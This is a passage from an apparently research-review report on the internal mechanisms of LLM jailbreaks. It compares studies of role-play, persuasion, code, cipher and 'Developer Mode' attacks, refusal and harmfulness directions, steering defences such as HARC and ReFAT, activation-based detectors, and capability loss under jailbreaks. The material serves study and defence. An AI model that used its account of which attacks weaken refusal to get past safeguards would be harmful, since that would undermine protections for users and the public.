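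There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. For each jailbreak, the researchers reported the signal at the token where it peaked, which makes a strong signal easier to find. And a direction built by comparing harmful and harmless text might respond to the subject matter, such as explosives, even if the model hasn't judged its own answer to be wrong.

In *Align in Depth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report what looks like the opposite trend, with harmful and harmless content becoming harder to tell apart in a model's activations as a harmful answer gets longer. Like Qi and colleagues, they also found that safety training has little effect after the opening of an answer. From the second to the eighth token of ready-made harmful answers, the safety-trained Llama 3 8B made predictions close to those of its base model.

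These findings can both be true, because Chua and colleagues looked for a signal near the start of the answer, while Zhang and colleagues looked at how separation changes as the answer continues. A signal could be clearly present after ten tokens and still fade over the next hundred. To test this, researchers would need to follow one signal through long answers from the same model.

Zhang and colleagues also blame the shortage of training examples that begin harmfully and end safely. Their method, DeepAlign, has a model rewrite a harmful request as a similar harmless one and collects an answer to the harmless version. It then trains the model so that its activations during a harmful answer move towards those for the harmless answer. This gave low or near-zero attack success rates on two models and six types of attack.

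### Training recognition to trigger refusal

If most jailbreaks leave some recognition of harm, a developer could try to make that recognition trigger refusal. Chua and colleagues designed HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, to do this. During training, it scores how closely the activations match the harmfulness and refusal directions, on a scale from −1 to 1. A harmful prompt then incurs this penalty:

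penalty = max(0, 0.5 − harmfulness score) + max(0, 0.5 − refusal score)

Suppose a prompt scores 0.6 for harmfulness and 0.1 for refusal, which is roughly the pattern with DAN. The harmfulness part of the penalty is 0 and the refusal part is 0.4, so training raises the refusal score. For harmless prompts, the penalty is the sum of any positive scores, so training lowers both scores. HARC also applies these penalties to the answer, trains the model to write refusals, and tries to keep its answers to harmless prompts unchanged.

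This formula raises each score separately on harmful prompts, without linking the two directly. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling arises indirectly during training. Still, the two directions became much more similar in the trained layers.

The table shows how often each jailbreak succeeded before and after training. PAP is a persuasion jailbreak.

| Jailbreak | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after | Qwen 2.5 7B, before | Qwen 2.5 7B, after |
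|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 47.0% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 14.0% |
| PAP | 65.5% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 4.0% |
| DeepInception | 24.5% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| CodeAttack | 35.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 34.0% |
| Average | 43.0% | 9.2% | 63.2% | 13.3% |

The averages fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama and 4.75 in Qwen. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data also lowered them, to 15.7% and 25.7%, but it made the models refuse 23.9% and 33.9% of the harmless requests in XSTest. With HARC, they refused only 3.5% and 2.6%, fewer than before any extra training. The added penalties therefore made refusal more selective as well as more robust.

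The results are less clear about why this works. Training only on the prompt or only on the answer reduced harmful answers about as much as training on both, so the model did not need to catch the harm while answering. The tests also left out DAN, the jailbreak with the clearest gap between recognising harm and refusing.

Results on CodeAttack barely improved. Chua and colleagues say this is because HARC can only amplify an existing signal, and CodeAttack prompts produce almost none. This doesn't fit well with the formula, which heavily penalises a harmful prompt that scores zero on both directions. A lack of similar prompts in the training data could explain the result just as well, and Chua and colleagues suggest including such prompts when computing the directions.

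HARC was not tested against attackers who know how it works. Someone with access to the model's weights could undo it by fine-tuning the model on about 160 harmful examples.

### Taking role-play apart

Role-play is a harder test for the targeted view than suffixes are, because a persona and scenario can come before the request. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* examined role-play in four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

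For each harmful request, the researchers wrote a harmless one with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output. They then put both versions into four role-play settings: academic analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and historical study. Without role-play, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark. Role-play reduced this to 10.4% or less, averaged across the four settings.

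To see what happened to the signs of harm, the researchers took the average activation for harmful requests and subtracted the average for their harmless counterparts. They did this with and without role-play, and calculated a projection score:

score = (d · r) / (r · r)

Here r is the difference without role-play and d is the difference with it. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A score of 1 means role-play left the difference at full strength along its original direction, and a score of 0 means nothing remained along that direction.

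Suppose r is (3, 4) both at the request and at the template tokens just before the answer, so r · r is 25. If d is (4, 2) at the request, then d · r is 12 + 8 = 20 and the score is 20/25 = 0.8. If d is (1.5, −0.5) at the template tokens, then d · r is 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 and the score is 2.5/25 = 0.1. The difference between harmful and harmless requests, d, has shrunk to about a third of its length and is now mostly perpendicular to r.

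The real scores were similar. In AdvBench cases where role-play had overturned a refusal, three of the models scored 0.75 to 0.80 at the request and 0.09 to 0.14 just before the answer. On HarmBench, the ranges were 0.79 to 0.85 and 0.17 to 0.25. The study calls this pattern "safety-relay attenuation", meaning that the distinction between harmful and harmless requests is still present at the request but has much less influence where the answer begins.

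This supports the targeted view more strongly than the experiments on suffixes do, because the persona and scenario could have changed the score at the request, yet most of the distinction remained. The instructions that followed the request could not have changed that score.

A model can still refuse when its score is low. When a model refused under role-play, its score just before the answer was 0.26 to 0.30 on AdvBench, so role-play had removed about 70% of the original difference even where the jailbreak failed. Successful jailbreaks removed more of it.

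The researchers caution that they describe a pattern in average activations and have not identified a mechanism that carries information from the request to the answer. They also note that the size of a difference does not measure how much information about harm the model retains. In three of the models, the plain prompts included a standing instruction to be a helpful assistant, which the role-play prompts lacked. Gemma had no such instruction in either case and showed the same pattern, which suggests that the instruction does not explain it, but this is evidence from only one model.

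### Restoring the signal

The study then tried to repair the damage by adding r − d to the activations just before the answer. With the best settings, this restored refusal in 100% of cases for Llama in all four role-play scenarios. The repair was less consistent elsewhere. In Qwen3 14B, it raised refusals by 99.2 percentage points in the security exercise but by only 0.2 points in the military scenario.

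These repairs show that activations at that point can control refusal. They are weaker evidence about how well the method would work on new prompts, because the researchers used the same requests to calculate and test the repairs, then reported the best settings.

A more careful experiment divided the role-play into a persona, a scenario and a set of instructions, and tested every combination. The table gives averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 across both benchmarks. Some answers were neither harmful nor refusals, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

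| Added to the request | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

All three parts together produce harmful answers more than twice as often as they would if their effects simply added up (about 36% of the time). The judge that labelled the answers was unsure about 16% of them in the full four-model experiment. Different labels could therefore change the smaller interactions between the parts, but the large effects of combining the scenario with the instructions would remain.

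The researchers also calculated how each part changed the average activation before the answer, then reversed that change on held-out requests. In Gemma, when the prompt had no persona, reversing the scenario's effect cut harmful answers by 71.7 percentage points. But reversing a scenario's effect also increased refusals of the requests' harmless counterparts, by 87.4 points in Gemma and 33.5 points in Llama.

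Because the side effect is so large, the fall in harmful answers is little evidence that the edit restored the model's ability to act on harm.

### Recognising harm and complying anyway

The role-play results partly support both views. The distinction between harmful and harmless requests survives at the request but is weak just before the answer, as we would expect if role-play interfered with refusal. The holistic view more easily explains how the parts of the prompt depend on one another, since a scenario may have little effect on a model until the instructions tell it what to do there.

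The targeted view could also explain this. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal score is at least 4, a harmful request scores 9, and each of the three parts of the role-play subtracts 2. One part lowers the score to 7 and two lower it to 5, so the model still refuses, but all three lower it to 3 and the model complies. The parts would then seem to work only in combination, even though each lowered the same score by the same small amount.

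One experiment came close to testing the holistic explanation. In Llama, three attention heads in one layer carried much of the scenario's effect. Replacing their outputs with those from a prompt without the scenario cut the rate of harmful answers by 56.2 percentage points. The researchers suspected that these heads might distinguish acting out a scenario from analysing it, so they exchanged the heads' outputs between prompts that asked for one or the other. This changed the model's compliance, but so did exchanging outputs between different wordings of the analysis prompt, so it is still unclear what the heads represent. Measuring the model's position on the Assistant Axis in the same prompts would test more directly whether role-play works through the persona.

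Models can also acknowledge a danger in writing and then help. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* cites *Knowing-but-Doing* (Qin, Lian and colleagues, 2026) for cases of harmful role-play in which the model's reasoning mentioned the safety risk. Qin and colleagues analyse these jailbreaks in terms of moral disengagement, the psychological term for how people excuse conduct that their own standards would normally forbid. Switching reasoning on also did little to protect Qwen3 14B in the role-play study, where it reduced the rate of harmful answers to AdvBench requests from 97.4% to 91.6%.

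Moral disengagement is a useful comparison because people who make excuses for an act usually know that it needs excusing. Similarly, a jailbroken model could represent a request as dangerous and also represent the situation as one in which answering is right, such as an authorised security exercise. The finding that a jailbroken model still recognises harm therefore doesn't rule out the holistic view, that jailbreaks change the model's whole context. It does count against a simpler version, in which role-play works by making the request look harmless.

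### Using the signal to detect jailbreaks

A model's recognition of harm may still be useful to developers when it doesn't lead to a refusal. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether the model's activation at the end of the instruction is closer to its activations for harmful or harmless requests. They tested it on jailbreaks that had succeeded and compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. On persuasion jailbreaks against Qwen2, Latent Guard was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

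This is also some of the most direct evidence that a model still recognises harm when persuaded to comply, since the detector used the model's activations to flag three-quarters of those prompts as harmful even though the model complied with them. In the other quarter, the persuasion may have changed how the model represented the request, or the detector may have missed the signal.

The harmfulness signal also changed little when the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. A detector based on this signal might therefore keep working even after fine-tuning has removed a model's refusals.

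Detecting harm is easier than using the same signal to restore refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied a jailbreak that supplies the beginning of the model's answer, using Qwen 2.5 1.5B. A monitor that read the model's representation of harm caught every harmful prompt under attack, with no false alarms. At best, adding the harm direction to the activations during the answer restored refusal of 71% to 83% of harmful requests, but the model then also refused 40% to 50% of harmless ones. Stronger steering made its output collapse.

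A detector that reads harmfulness directly should work best against jailbreaks like DAN, which leave the harmfulness signal strong. PAIR is harder to catch from the prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, because the signal appears only once the answer has begun. With CodeAttack, the signal is almost absent from the prompt and only moderate in the answer. A jailbreak that hid the harm in both places would leave the detector with no signal.

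## Do different jailbreaks work the same way?

Chua and colleagues found that a persona jailbreak, a rewriting jailbreak and a code jailbreak each weakened a different combination of signals, but they tested only one of each kind. If all jailbreaks worked through one mechanism, a developer who repaired it could block attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas if jailbreaks produce the same outcome through several mechanisms, repairing one may do nothing to stop attacks that use the others.

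### Turning a jailbreak into a vector

The best-known evidence for a shared mechanism comes from *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. Ball and colleagues studied 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, using four models that were fairly easy to jailbreak and three Llama models that were much harder.

To build a jailbreak vector, the researchers applied the difference-of-means method to a model's activations on 282 requests with and without a jailbreak. They took the activations at the last token of the instruction in a middle layer. The vector is the average change that one type of jailbreak makes to these activations.

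In the four easier models, the vectors for different jailbreaks had mean cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66. Some of this similarity could be an artefact, because activations in language models tend to cluster in one region. But two control vectors were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors. One represented happiness, and the other came from translating requests into Italian, which didn't jailbreak the models.

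The researchers then tested whether a vector from one type of jailbreak could stop the others. They took prompts that had already jailbroken a model and subtracted a vector from the activations at every token. In Vicuna 13B, at most 13% of the jailbreaks still worked on average, whichever vector they subtracted. The vector for optimised suffixes stopped every jailbreak they tried, including role-play, in three models. Adding jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests also made models comply.

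*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports a similar result for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. A direction computed from one dataset of jailbreaks protected the model against jailbreaks from other datasets. But all the jailbreaks used the same image format, so the result shows transfer between requests more than between types of jailbreak.

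The steering in Ball and colleagues' experiment was not very precise. A random vector of the same length stopped 29% to 43% of jailbreaks in the four easier models, sometimes because the answer no longer addressed the question. Qwen1.5 14B, where the jailbreak vectors worked best, also lost up to 16 percentage points on a test of general knowledge.

This also doesn't prove a shared mechanism, because subtracting a jailbreak vector might stop other jailbreaks by making the model more likely to refuse any request, regardless of what those jailbreaks changed. In every easier model except MPT 7B, the jailbreak vectors pointed away from the harmfulness direction. Subtracting one therefore made the model represent a request as more harmful, and adding the harmfulness direction makes models refuse even harmless questions.

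### What the vectors have in common

Ball and colleagues checked how much of the result depended on harmfulness by removing the harmfulness direction from each jailbreak vector and repeating the experiment. The table shows how many previously successful jailbreaks still worked.

| Model | Full jailbreak vector | Harmfulness removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
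| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58% | 80% |

Without the harmfulness direction, the vectors were much less effective in every model here except MPT. But in the easier models, they were still almost as similar to one another as before.

These results are compatible, because the part of a vector that makes it similar to another can differ from the part that lets it restore refusal. Suppose two jailbreak vectors are (−2, 4, 2) and (−2, 4, −2), where the first number is the change in harmfulness. Their cosine similarity is 16/24, or 0.67. Removing the first number leaves (4, 2) and (4, −2), with a similarity of 12/20, or 0.6. The vectors are still similar because of the 4 they share, but if refusal depends mostly on harmfulness, they have lost most of their ability to restore refusal.

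It is unclear what that second number represents in a real model. It has some effect, because the reduced vectors still stopped more jailbreaks than random ones did. On the holistic view, it might be a change of persona or task that many jailbreaks share. A more mundane possibility is that most jailbreaks surround a short question with long instructions, and the vectors partly reflect that difference. The Italian control doesn't rule this out, because the translated questions still have no instructions around them. Long, elaborate prompts that fail to jailbreak the model would be a better control. Ball and colleagues also point out that a single direction may not capture everything the model represents about harm, in which case removing that direction would leave some of it behind.

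The loss of harmfulness also did not predict which jailbreaks worked. Asking for the answer as a poem was among the jailbreaks that reduced harmfulness most, but it succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. A persona called the "evil confidant" reduced harmfulness less in Qwen and succeeded about 96% of the time.

Ball and colleagues left out jailbreaks that use Base64 or ROT13, which is an important gap for the coverage view. We can't tell from their vectors whether encoded requests share a mechanism with role-play and suffixes.

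### One repair for four attacks

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim for a common mechanism in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. They studied optimised suffixes, PAIR, AutoDAN and a collection of handwritten jailbreaks on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. All four types of attack moved the models' activations away from a direction the researchers call the refusal feature, which they found by comparing harmful and harmless requests.

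They then reset each jailbroken prompt's score along this direction to the average for the same harmful requests without a jailbreak. In the two-number example from the start of the report, this would raise the refusal score of a jailbroken activation of (1, −1) from −0.2 to 5.6 and leave its sideways score at 1.4. The reset sharply reduced the success of all four attacks in all three models, without making the models' output worse.

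The models might also refuse a harmless request if it were given the same score. The experiment shows that none of these attacks disabled the steps that turn a high score into a refusal, but the attacks could still have lowered the score for different reasons.

The result also seems to contradict Chua and colleagues, who found that PAIR left refusal active. The disagreement may be mostly about what each paper calls "refusal". Yu and colleagues measured activations at the last token of the user's turn and describe their refusal feature as a predictor of how harmful a request is, so it may be closer to what Chua and colleagues call harmfulness, which PAIR did lower.

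Yu and colleagues also turned their finding into a training method, ReFAT. It removes the refusal feature from the activations for harmful requests during much of the training and trains the model to refuse anyway, so the model must learn to recognise harm without the most obvious sign of it. The figures for Mistral 7B are attack success rates after ReFAT and after ordinary refusal training on the same data.

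| Attack | Before training | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | 63.5% | 57.5% | 16.6% |
| PAIR | 69.7% | 43.4% | 21.8% |
| AutoDAN | 77.4% | 50.1% | 28.5% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 72.9% | 15.3% | 6.5% |

ReFAT helped against four quite different attacks without training on any of them, which is good evidence that the attacks have something in common. After ReFAT, Mistral complied with 88.4% of harmless requests that sound harmful, down from 92.4%. Ordinary refusal training caused the same drop.

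Some suffixes still worked on the ReFAT version of Llama 3, often by getting it to answer in another language or in very colloquial English. Yu and colleagues had computed the refusal feature from more conventional instructions and suggest using more varied ones. The coverage view would predict this kind of gap. *Steering Beyond the Support* raises the same concern about defences that steer a model using examples of known jailbreaks, which it describes as failing on unseen attacks.

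### Probes that fail on unfamiliar attacks

The main evidence against a shared mechanism comes from Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts, using 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests, and tested them on five open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. They trained probes on the models' activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether an attempt would succeed.

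On the types of attack they were trained on, the probes were over 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. The researchers also repeatedly trained the probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested them on the one left out. Average accuracy on the omitted attack ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the kind of probe, where guessing would give 50%. It was consistently above 70% only for Ministral 8B, which had little safety training.

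Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt. But their probes could also have failed simply because they learned to identify the attack method. Success rates vary greatly between methods. The median on Ministral was 26%, but one role-play prompt succeeded over 90% of the time. A probe could therefore predict success quite well from the method alone. It would then have little basis for predicting the success of a new method, even if every method worked the same way inside the model.

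An earlier version of the study, by Kirch, Field and Casper, found that jailbroken prompts in Gemma 7B clustered by attack method, so a probe could tell the methods apart. But prompts built from the same template share most of their words, so we would expect some clustering regardless of how the attacks work.

Ball and colleagues' vectors capture the difference between a request with and without a jailbreak, while the probes distinguish jailbreaks that succeed from jailbreaks that fail. If every jailbreak lowered the same refusal score, but some didn't lower it enough, the vectors would look alike. Whether a particular attempt succeeded might still depend on details specific to each attack.

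### Testing the probes' features

Kirch and colleagues tested whether the features their probes found affected behaviour. They used the probes to alter activations in a middle layer and gave the models 100 plain harmful requests. They limited the strength of each intervention to keep the models' general knowledge roughly intact. Without any intervention, the five models complied with 21.0% of the requests on average.

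The linear probe, which uses a single direction, could raise compliance to 27.8% or lower it to 15.2%. A small neural network, which can detect more complex patterns, raised it to 41.0% or lowered it to 4.8%. Fine-tuning the models on the same data reduced compliance only to 11.8%. The researchers conclude that the features behind jailbreaks are non-linear, meaning no single direction captures them.

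However, a third type of probe, a small transformer, was also non-linear and did no better than the linear one at raising compliance (24.4%). The linear method also made the same change to every activation, whereas the neural network calculated a separate change for each one and repeated the calculation until it approached a target. This tailoring may account for some of the neural network's advantage.

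These causal tests provide little evidence about whether attacks have separate mechanisms, because each probe was trained on all the attack types together. One probe could even change a model's response to plain requests containing no jailbreak, which is some evidence for a shared feature. Kirch and colleagues accept that universal features may exist in a form their probes cannot detect.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

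A jailbreak may also work differently for different requests, so an average over hundreds of prompts might not describe any of them well. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* presents LOCA, a method that explains a single successful jailbreak by finding a few changes that would undo it.

LOCA uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation into a large set of concepts, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label a concept by looking at the text that activates it. LOCA compares a jailbroken prompt with the plain request that the model refused. It estimates which concept, at which token, would do most to restore the refusal if set to its strength in the plain request. It makes that change, recalculates and repeats.

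Llama 3.1 8B refused after six to eight changes on average, Gemma 3 27B after about nine, Qwen 3 8B after ten, and Gemma 2 2B after twelve. Two earlier methods, adapted to the same task, usually failed even after twenty changes.

In one example, Llama had helped with a request about illegal firearms after an AutoDAN prompt stated that it was in a "Developer Mode". Two changes in a middle layer restored refusal. One strengthened a concept associated with harmful requests, at a template token just before the answer. The other weakened a concept associated with requests for computer code, at a punctuation mark in the prompt. This jailbreak therefore appears to have worked both as the targeted view describes, by weakening the concept associated with harmful requests, and as the holistic view describes, by making the model treat the request partly as a programming task.

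### Does a small repair mean a small cause?

A few changes near the point that determines whether a model refuses could restore refusal even after a jailbreak that had altered thousands of other things, just as an emergency brake stops a train whatever made it go too fast. These results therefore don't show that a jailbreak changes only six or nine things.

LOCA also searched a very large number of possible changes. In the firearms example, the prompt had several hundred tokens and the autoencoder had more than 125,000 concepts, which gives tens of millions of token-concept pairs. Finding a handful that work together is less surprising with so many options.

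LOCA matches each token in the jailbreak to a token in the plain request. In one of the study's checks, matching the instruction tokens at random worked about as well as the standard method. The researchers suggest that most tokens in the plain request carry similar information about safety, so copying from any of them would help. If so, LOCA may restore refusal by adding a general signal of harm, without reversing what the jailbreak did.

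The labels can also be misleading. When the researchers applied LOCA to an earlier layer in the firearms example, the fifth and last change strengthened a concept associated with harmless questions, but the model then refused. They think they probably misunderstood that concept.

LOCA counts a refusal as restored when the model's first token matches the first token of the original refusal. This test can be wrong because a harmful answer may begin with the same token. That happened in 10% of the Llama pairs the researchers examined. They also checked full answers for 50 Llama jailbreaks, and LOCA still outperformed the earlier methods.

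The small number of changes is therefore good evidence that refusal is easy to restore, but weak evidence about how much a jailbreak disturbs the model. Researchers could test whether jailbreaks share a cause by counting how often LOCA picks the same concepts for different types of attack.

### Different routes to the same decision

Two jailbreaks could change different things inside a model but have the same effect on the value that determines whether it refuses. Suppose a model scores how dangerous a request is and how real the situation seems, multiplies the two scores, and refuses if the product is above 0.5. A plain harmful request scores 0.9 on both, so the product is 0.81 and the model refuses. Rewriting the request lowers the danger score to 0.1, while placing it in a fictional story lowers the reality score to 0.1. In either case the other score stays at 0.9, so the product is 0.09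 and the model complies.

If a researcher measured only the result, the two jailbreaks would appear to work identically, and resetting the result to 0.81 would stop both. Measuring the danger score would reveal that they worked differently. Resetting that score to 0.9 would stop the rewritten request but not the story.

Several findings suggest that real models work somewhat like this. In early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's prompt. By the middle layers, it mostly changed punctuation marks and the template tokens just before the answer. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that the attention heads disturbed by jailbreaks in Llama 3 70B were mainly in the first few layers, while heads that kept responding to harmful content were mainly in later ones. Part of this work used only 50 samples. Ball and colleagues' vectors worked much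 better when they came from the middle layers of Qwen than from early or late ones.

The multiplication example has a single final result, but a model can have several independent refusal directions, so there may be more than one result to measure. Still, the example explains why a repair close to the decision might work against many attacks but miss some. ReFAT and the jailbreak vectors act on signals that many attacks weaken. They may not help with an encoded request if the model never detects the harm in it.

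Jailbreaks also affect the start of the answer differently in different models. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, applied nine types of jailbreak to 100 harmful requests in Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.8 27B. For each prompt, they took the 100 most likely first tokens of the answer, made the model begin with each one and sampled 100 continuations. They called a first token high-risk if at least half of the continuations were harmful. When a jailbreak's most likely first token was high-risk, they checked whether that token was also among the top 100 for the plain request.

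In Gemma 4, the token was missing from the plain request's top 100 in 75.6% of these cases, so the jailbreak had made the model open its answer differently. In 56.7% of Qwen 3.8's cases, the token appeared for the plain request but was not high-risk there, so the jailbreak had also changed what followed the opening. Gemma 3's results were more mixed, and in 18.8% of cases the token was already high-risk without the jailbreak.

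The Qwen result qualifies the idea that a jailbreak only has to get the model past a refusal in its first few words. However, one token is a very short opening, and a word like "The" can begin almost any answer. Zhou and Wang describe these as observable patterns and don't claim to have found their causes. Because the percentages combine all nine jailbreaks, they show that the mix of patterns differs between models but not which jailbreak produced which pattern.

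### Jailbreaks that work on several models

Jailbreaks often transfer from one model to another. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that across 20 open models, transfer was more predictable when two models represented harmless prompts in similar ways. They therefore argue that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not only gaps in safety training. But models with similar representations may also have had similar training, and so have similar gaps. Comparing models that share a base model but had different safety training would help separate these explanations.

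## What else changes in a jailbroken model?

When Arditi and colleagues suppressed the refusal direction, models did almost as well as before on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The targeted view implies that a jailbroken model should likewise keep its abilities, judgement and usual character, while the holistic view implies that some of these should change. Abilities are the easiest of these to test.

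### The jailbreak tax

A loss of ability is hard to measure on harmful requests. Few people can grade instructions for a weapon, and a grader who found mistakes wouldn't know whether the model would have made them without the jailbreak. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by using harmless questions with known answers, mainly 1,000 school mathematics problems and 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity. They made models refuse these questions, jailbroke the models, and checked their answers.

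For Llama models, the researchers produced the refusals with a standing instruction or fine-tuning. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's existing safety training and reworded the mathematics problems to sound criminal, so that a sum about apples became one about bombs. Because odd wording alone could make a problem harder, they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that the model solved in that form.

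The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's original accuracy that the jailbreak removes, counting only the questions that the model answers:

tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school problems. PAIR, the automated rewriting attack, imposed a tax of up to 91%, which would leave an accuracy of about 8%. The highest tax in any experiment was 92%. Many-shot jailbreaks imposed almost no tax, although they worked less than 20% of the time on the biosecurity questions. An instruction that cancelled the ban imposed no tax, so making the model refuse had not damaged its abilities.

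How often a jailbreak worked was not clearly related to how much it reduced accuracy. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related attack called TAP got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from rewriting the question, because a rewrite can drop a number that the model needs. Nikolić and colleagues told TAP's rewriting model to keep the core information, but TAP still reduced Llama's accuracy on the hardest competition problems by over 40%. A model can also reason badly about an intact question. In one example, a many-shot prompt got a model to compare two workers' earnings, but the model split 20 shipments between different pay rates for no reason and answered 7 kilograms instead of 20.

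These drops in performance don't clearly support either the targeted or the holistic view. Many-shot jailbreaks rely on context more obviously than most, yet they were among those that reduced performance the least. However, the examples in these prompts were on the forbidden subject, so they may also have helped the model answer correctly.

### Stronger models lose less

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards, and 19 used ciphers. The researchers gave the models harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology benchmarks. They tried ten ways of asking for each answer and counted the best result, since a determined attacker would look for the most effective prompt.

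The least capable model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, reasoning at maximum effort, lost 7.7%. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, with the jailbroken figures averaged over the jailbreaks.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, no jailbreak | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, no jailbreak | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
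| ProtocolQA | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| VCT Text | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |

Most of Opus 4.6's loss came from CloningScenarios, a benchmark of long problems about cloning DNA. The average loss on the other four benchmarks was about 3.5%.

Much of the improvement seems to come from being better at reading ciphers. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts and found that models that decoded a question successfully were much more likely to answer it correctly, and that Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that defeated Haiku 4.5. Role-play and other jailbreaks without ciphers reduced performance much less from Sonnet 4 upwards, and optimised suffixes had almost no effect on performance in any of the models. These results roughly match the coverage view, which predicts few side effects beyond difficulty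 handling an odd format. The result for suffixes also fits the targeted view.

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that need more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning before answering raised accuracy by 25 percentage points without a jailbreak. The loss was 12.0% on WMDP Bio, where reasoning added only about one point. Jailbreaks that added more text also caused larger losses, even among those without ciphers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a complicated prompt uses up capacity the model needs for reasoning, and that small errors then build up from step to step. They didn't test this explanation, and they call the link with reasoning suggestive because it is based on five benchmarks.

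In a preliminary test, nine jailbreaks lowered Opus 4.6's score by an average of 40% on open-ended biology tasks that required it to use tools and delegate work to other agents. The ROT13 cipher lowered it by only 1.7%, while a prompt built from many examples lowered it by 75.6%. The model often switched back to ordinary English when it was supposed to stay in cipher, so a better-designed attack might produce a different figure.

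This test used a "helpful-only" version of Opus 4.6, which lacks the usual training to refuse. The model had little refusal to disable, so disabling it is unlikely to explain such a large loss. The main experiment has a similar limitation because its questions were harmless. It measures how much a jailbreak's text interferes with answering, and the effect may differ when the same text overcomes a refusal.

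Nikolić and colleagues had found that greater capability didn't reduce the jailbreak tax, which was about as high in the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 as in the 8-billion one. The two studies may disagree because they used different attacks. Every jailbreak in the Claude study applies a fixed template, whereas PAIR has another model rewrite the question. A more capable model can read a harder cipher, but it can't recover information that a rewrite has removed. Losses may therefore not shrink with capability when an attack rewrites the question.

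### Why a small tax is weak evidence

If a jailbroken model loses little capability, the jailbreak is unlikely to work by confusing the model. A small loss is much weaker evidence that only refusal has changed, because a model that has taken on a different persona can be just as competent.

A language model's character can also change without its ability changing. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) strengthened what they call the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, the feature mentioned earlier that is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The model then recommended illegal acts more often but didn't make more factual errors.

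*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same separation after fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, fine-tuned to answer in a malicious character, became malicious even on harmless questions, but their scores on a broad test of academic knowledge hardly changed. Fine-tuning on ordinary bad advice did lower the scores, so the malicious models would look healthier if judged by this test alone.

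A small jailbreak tax can be weak evidence that a jailbreak only disables refusal. Suppose the probability of a small tax is 0.9 if the jailbreak only disables refusal and 0.7 if it brings in a new persona. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, finding a small tax raises the probability of the first from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%.

A large jailbreak tax is also ambiguous, because a difficult cipher could take up most of a model's capacity while its persona remained the ordinary Assistant. To tell whether a jailbreak disables refusal or changes the model's whole context, researchers need to examine the model's judgement and character directly.

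### Similar compliance, different damage

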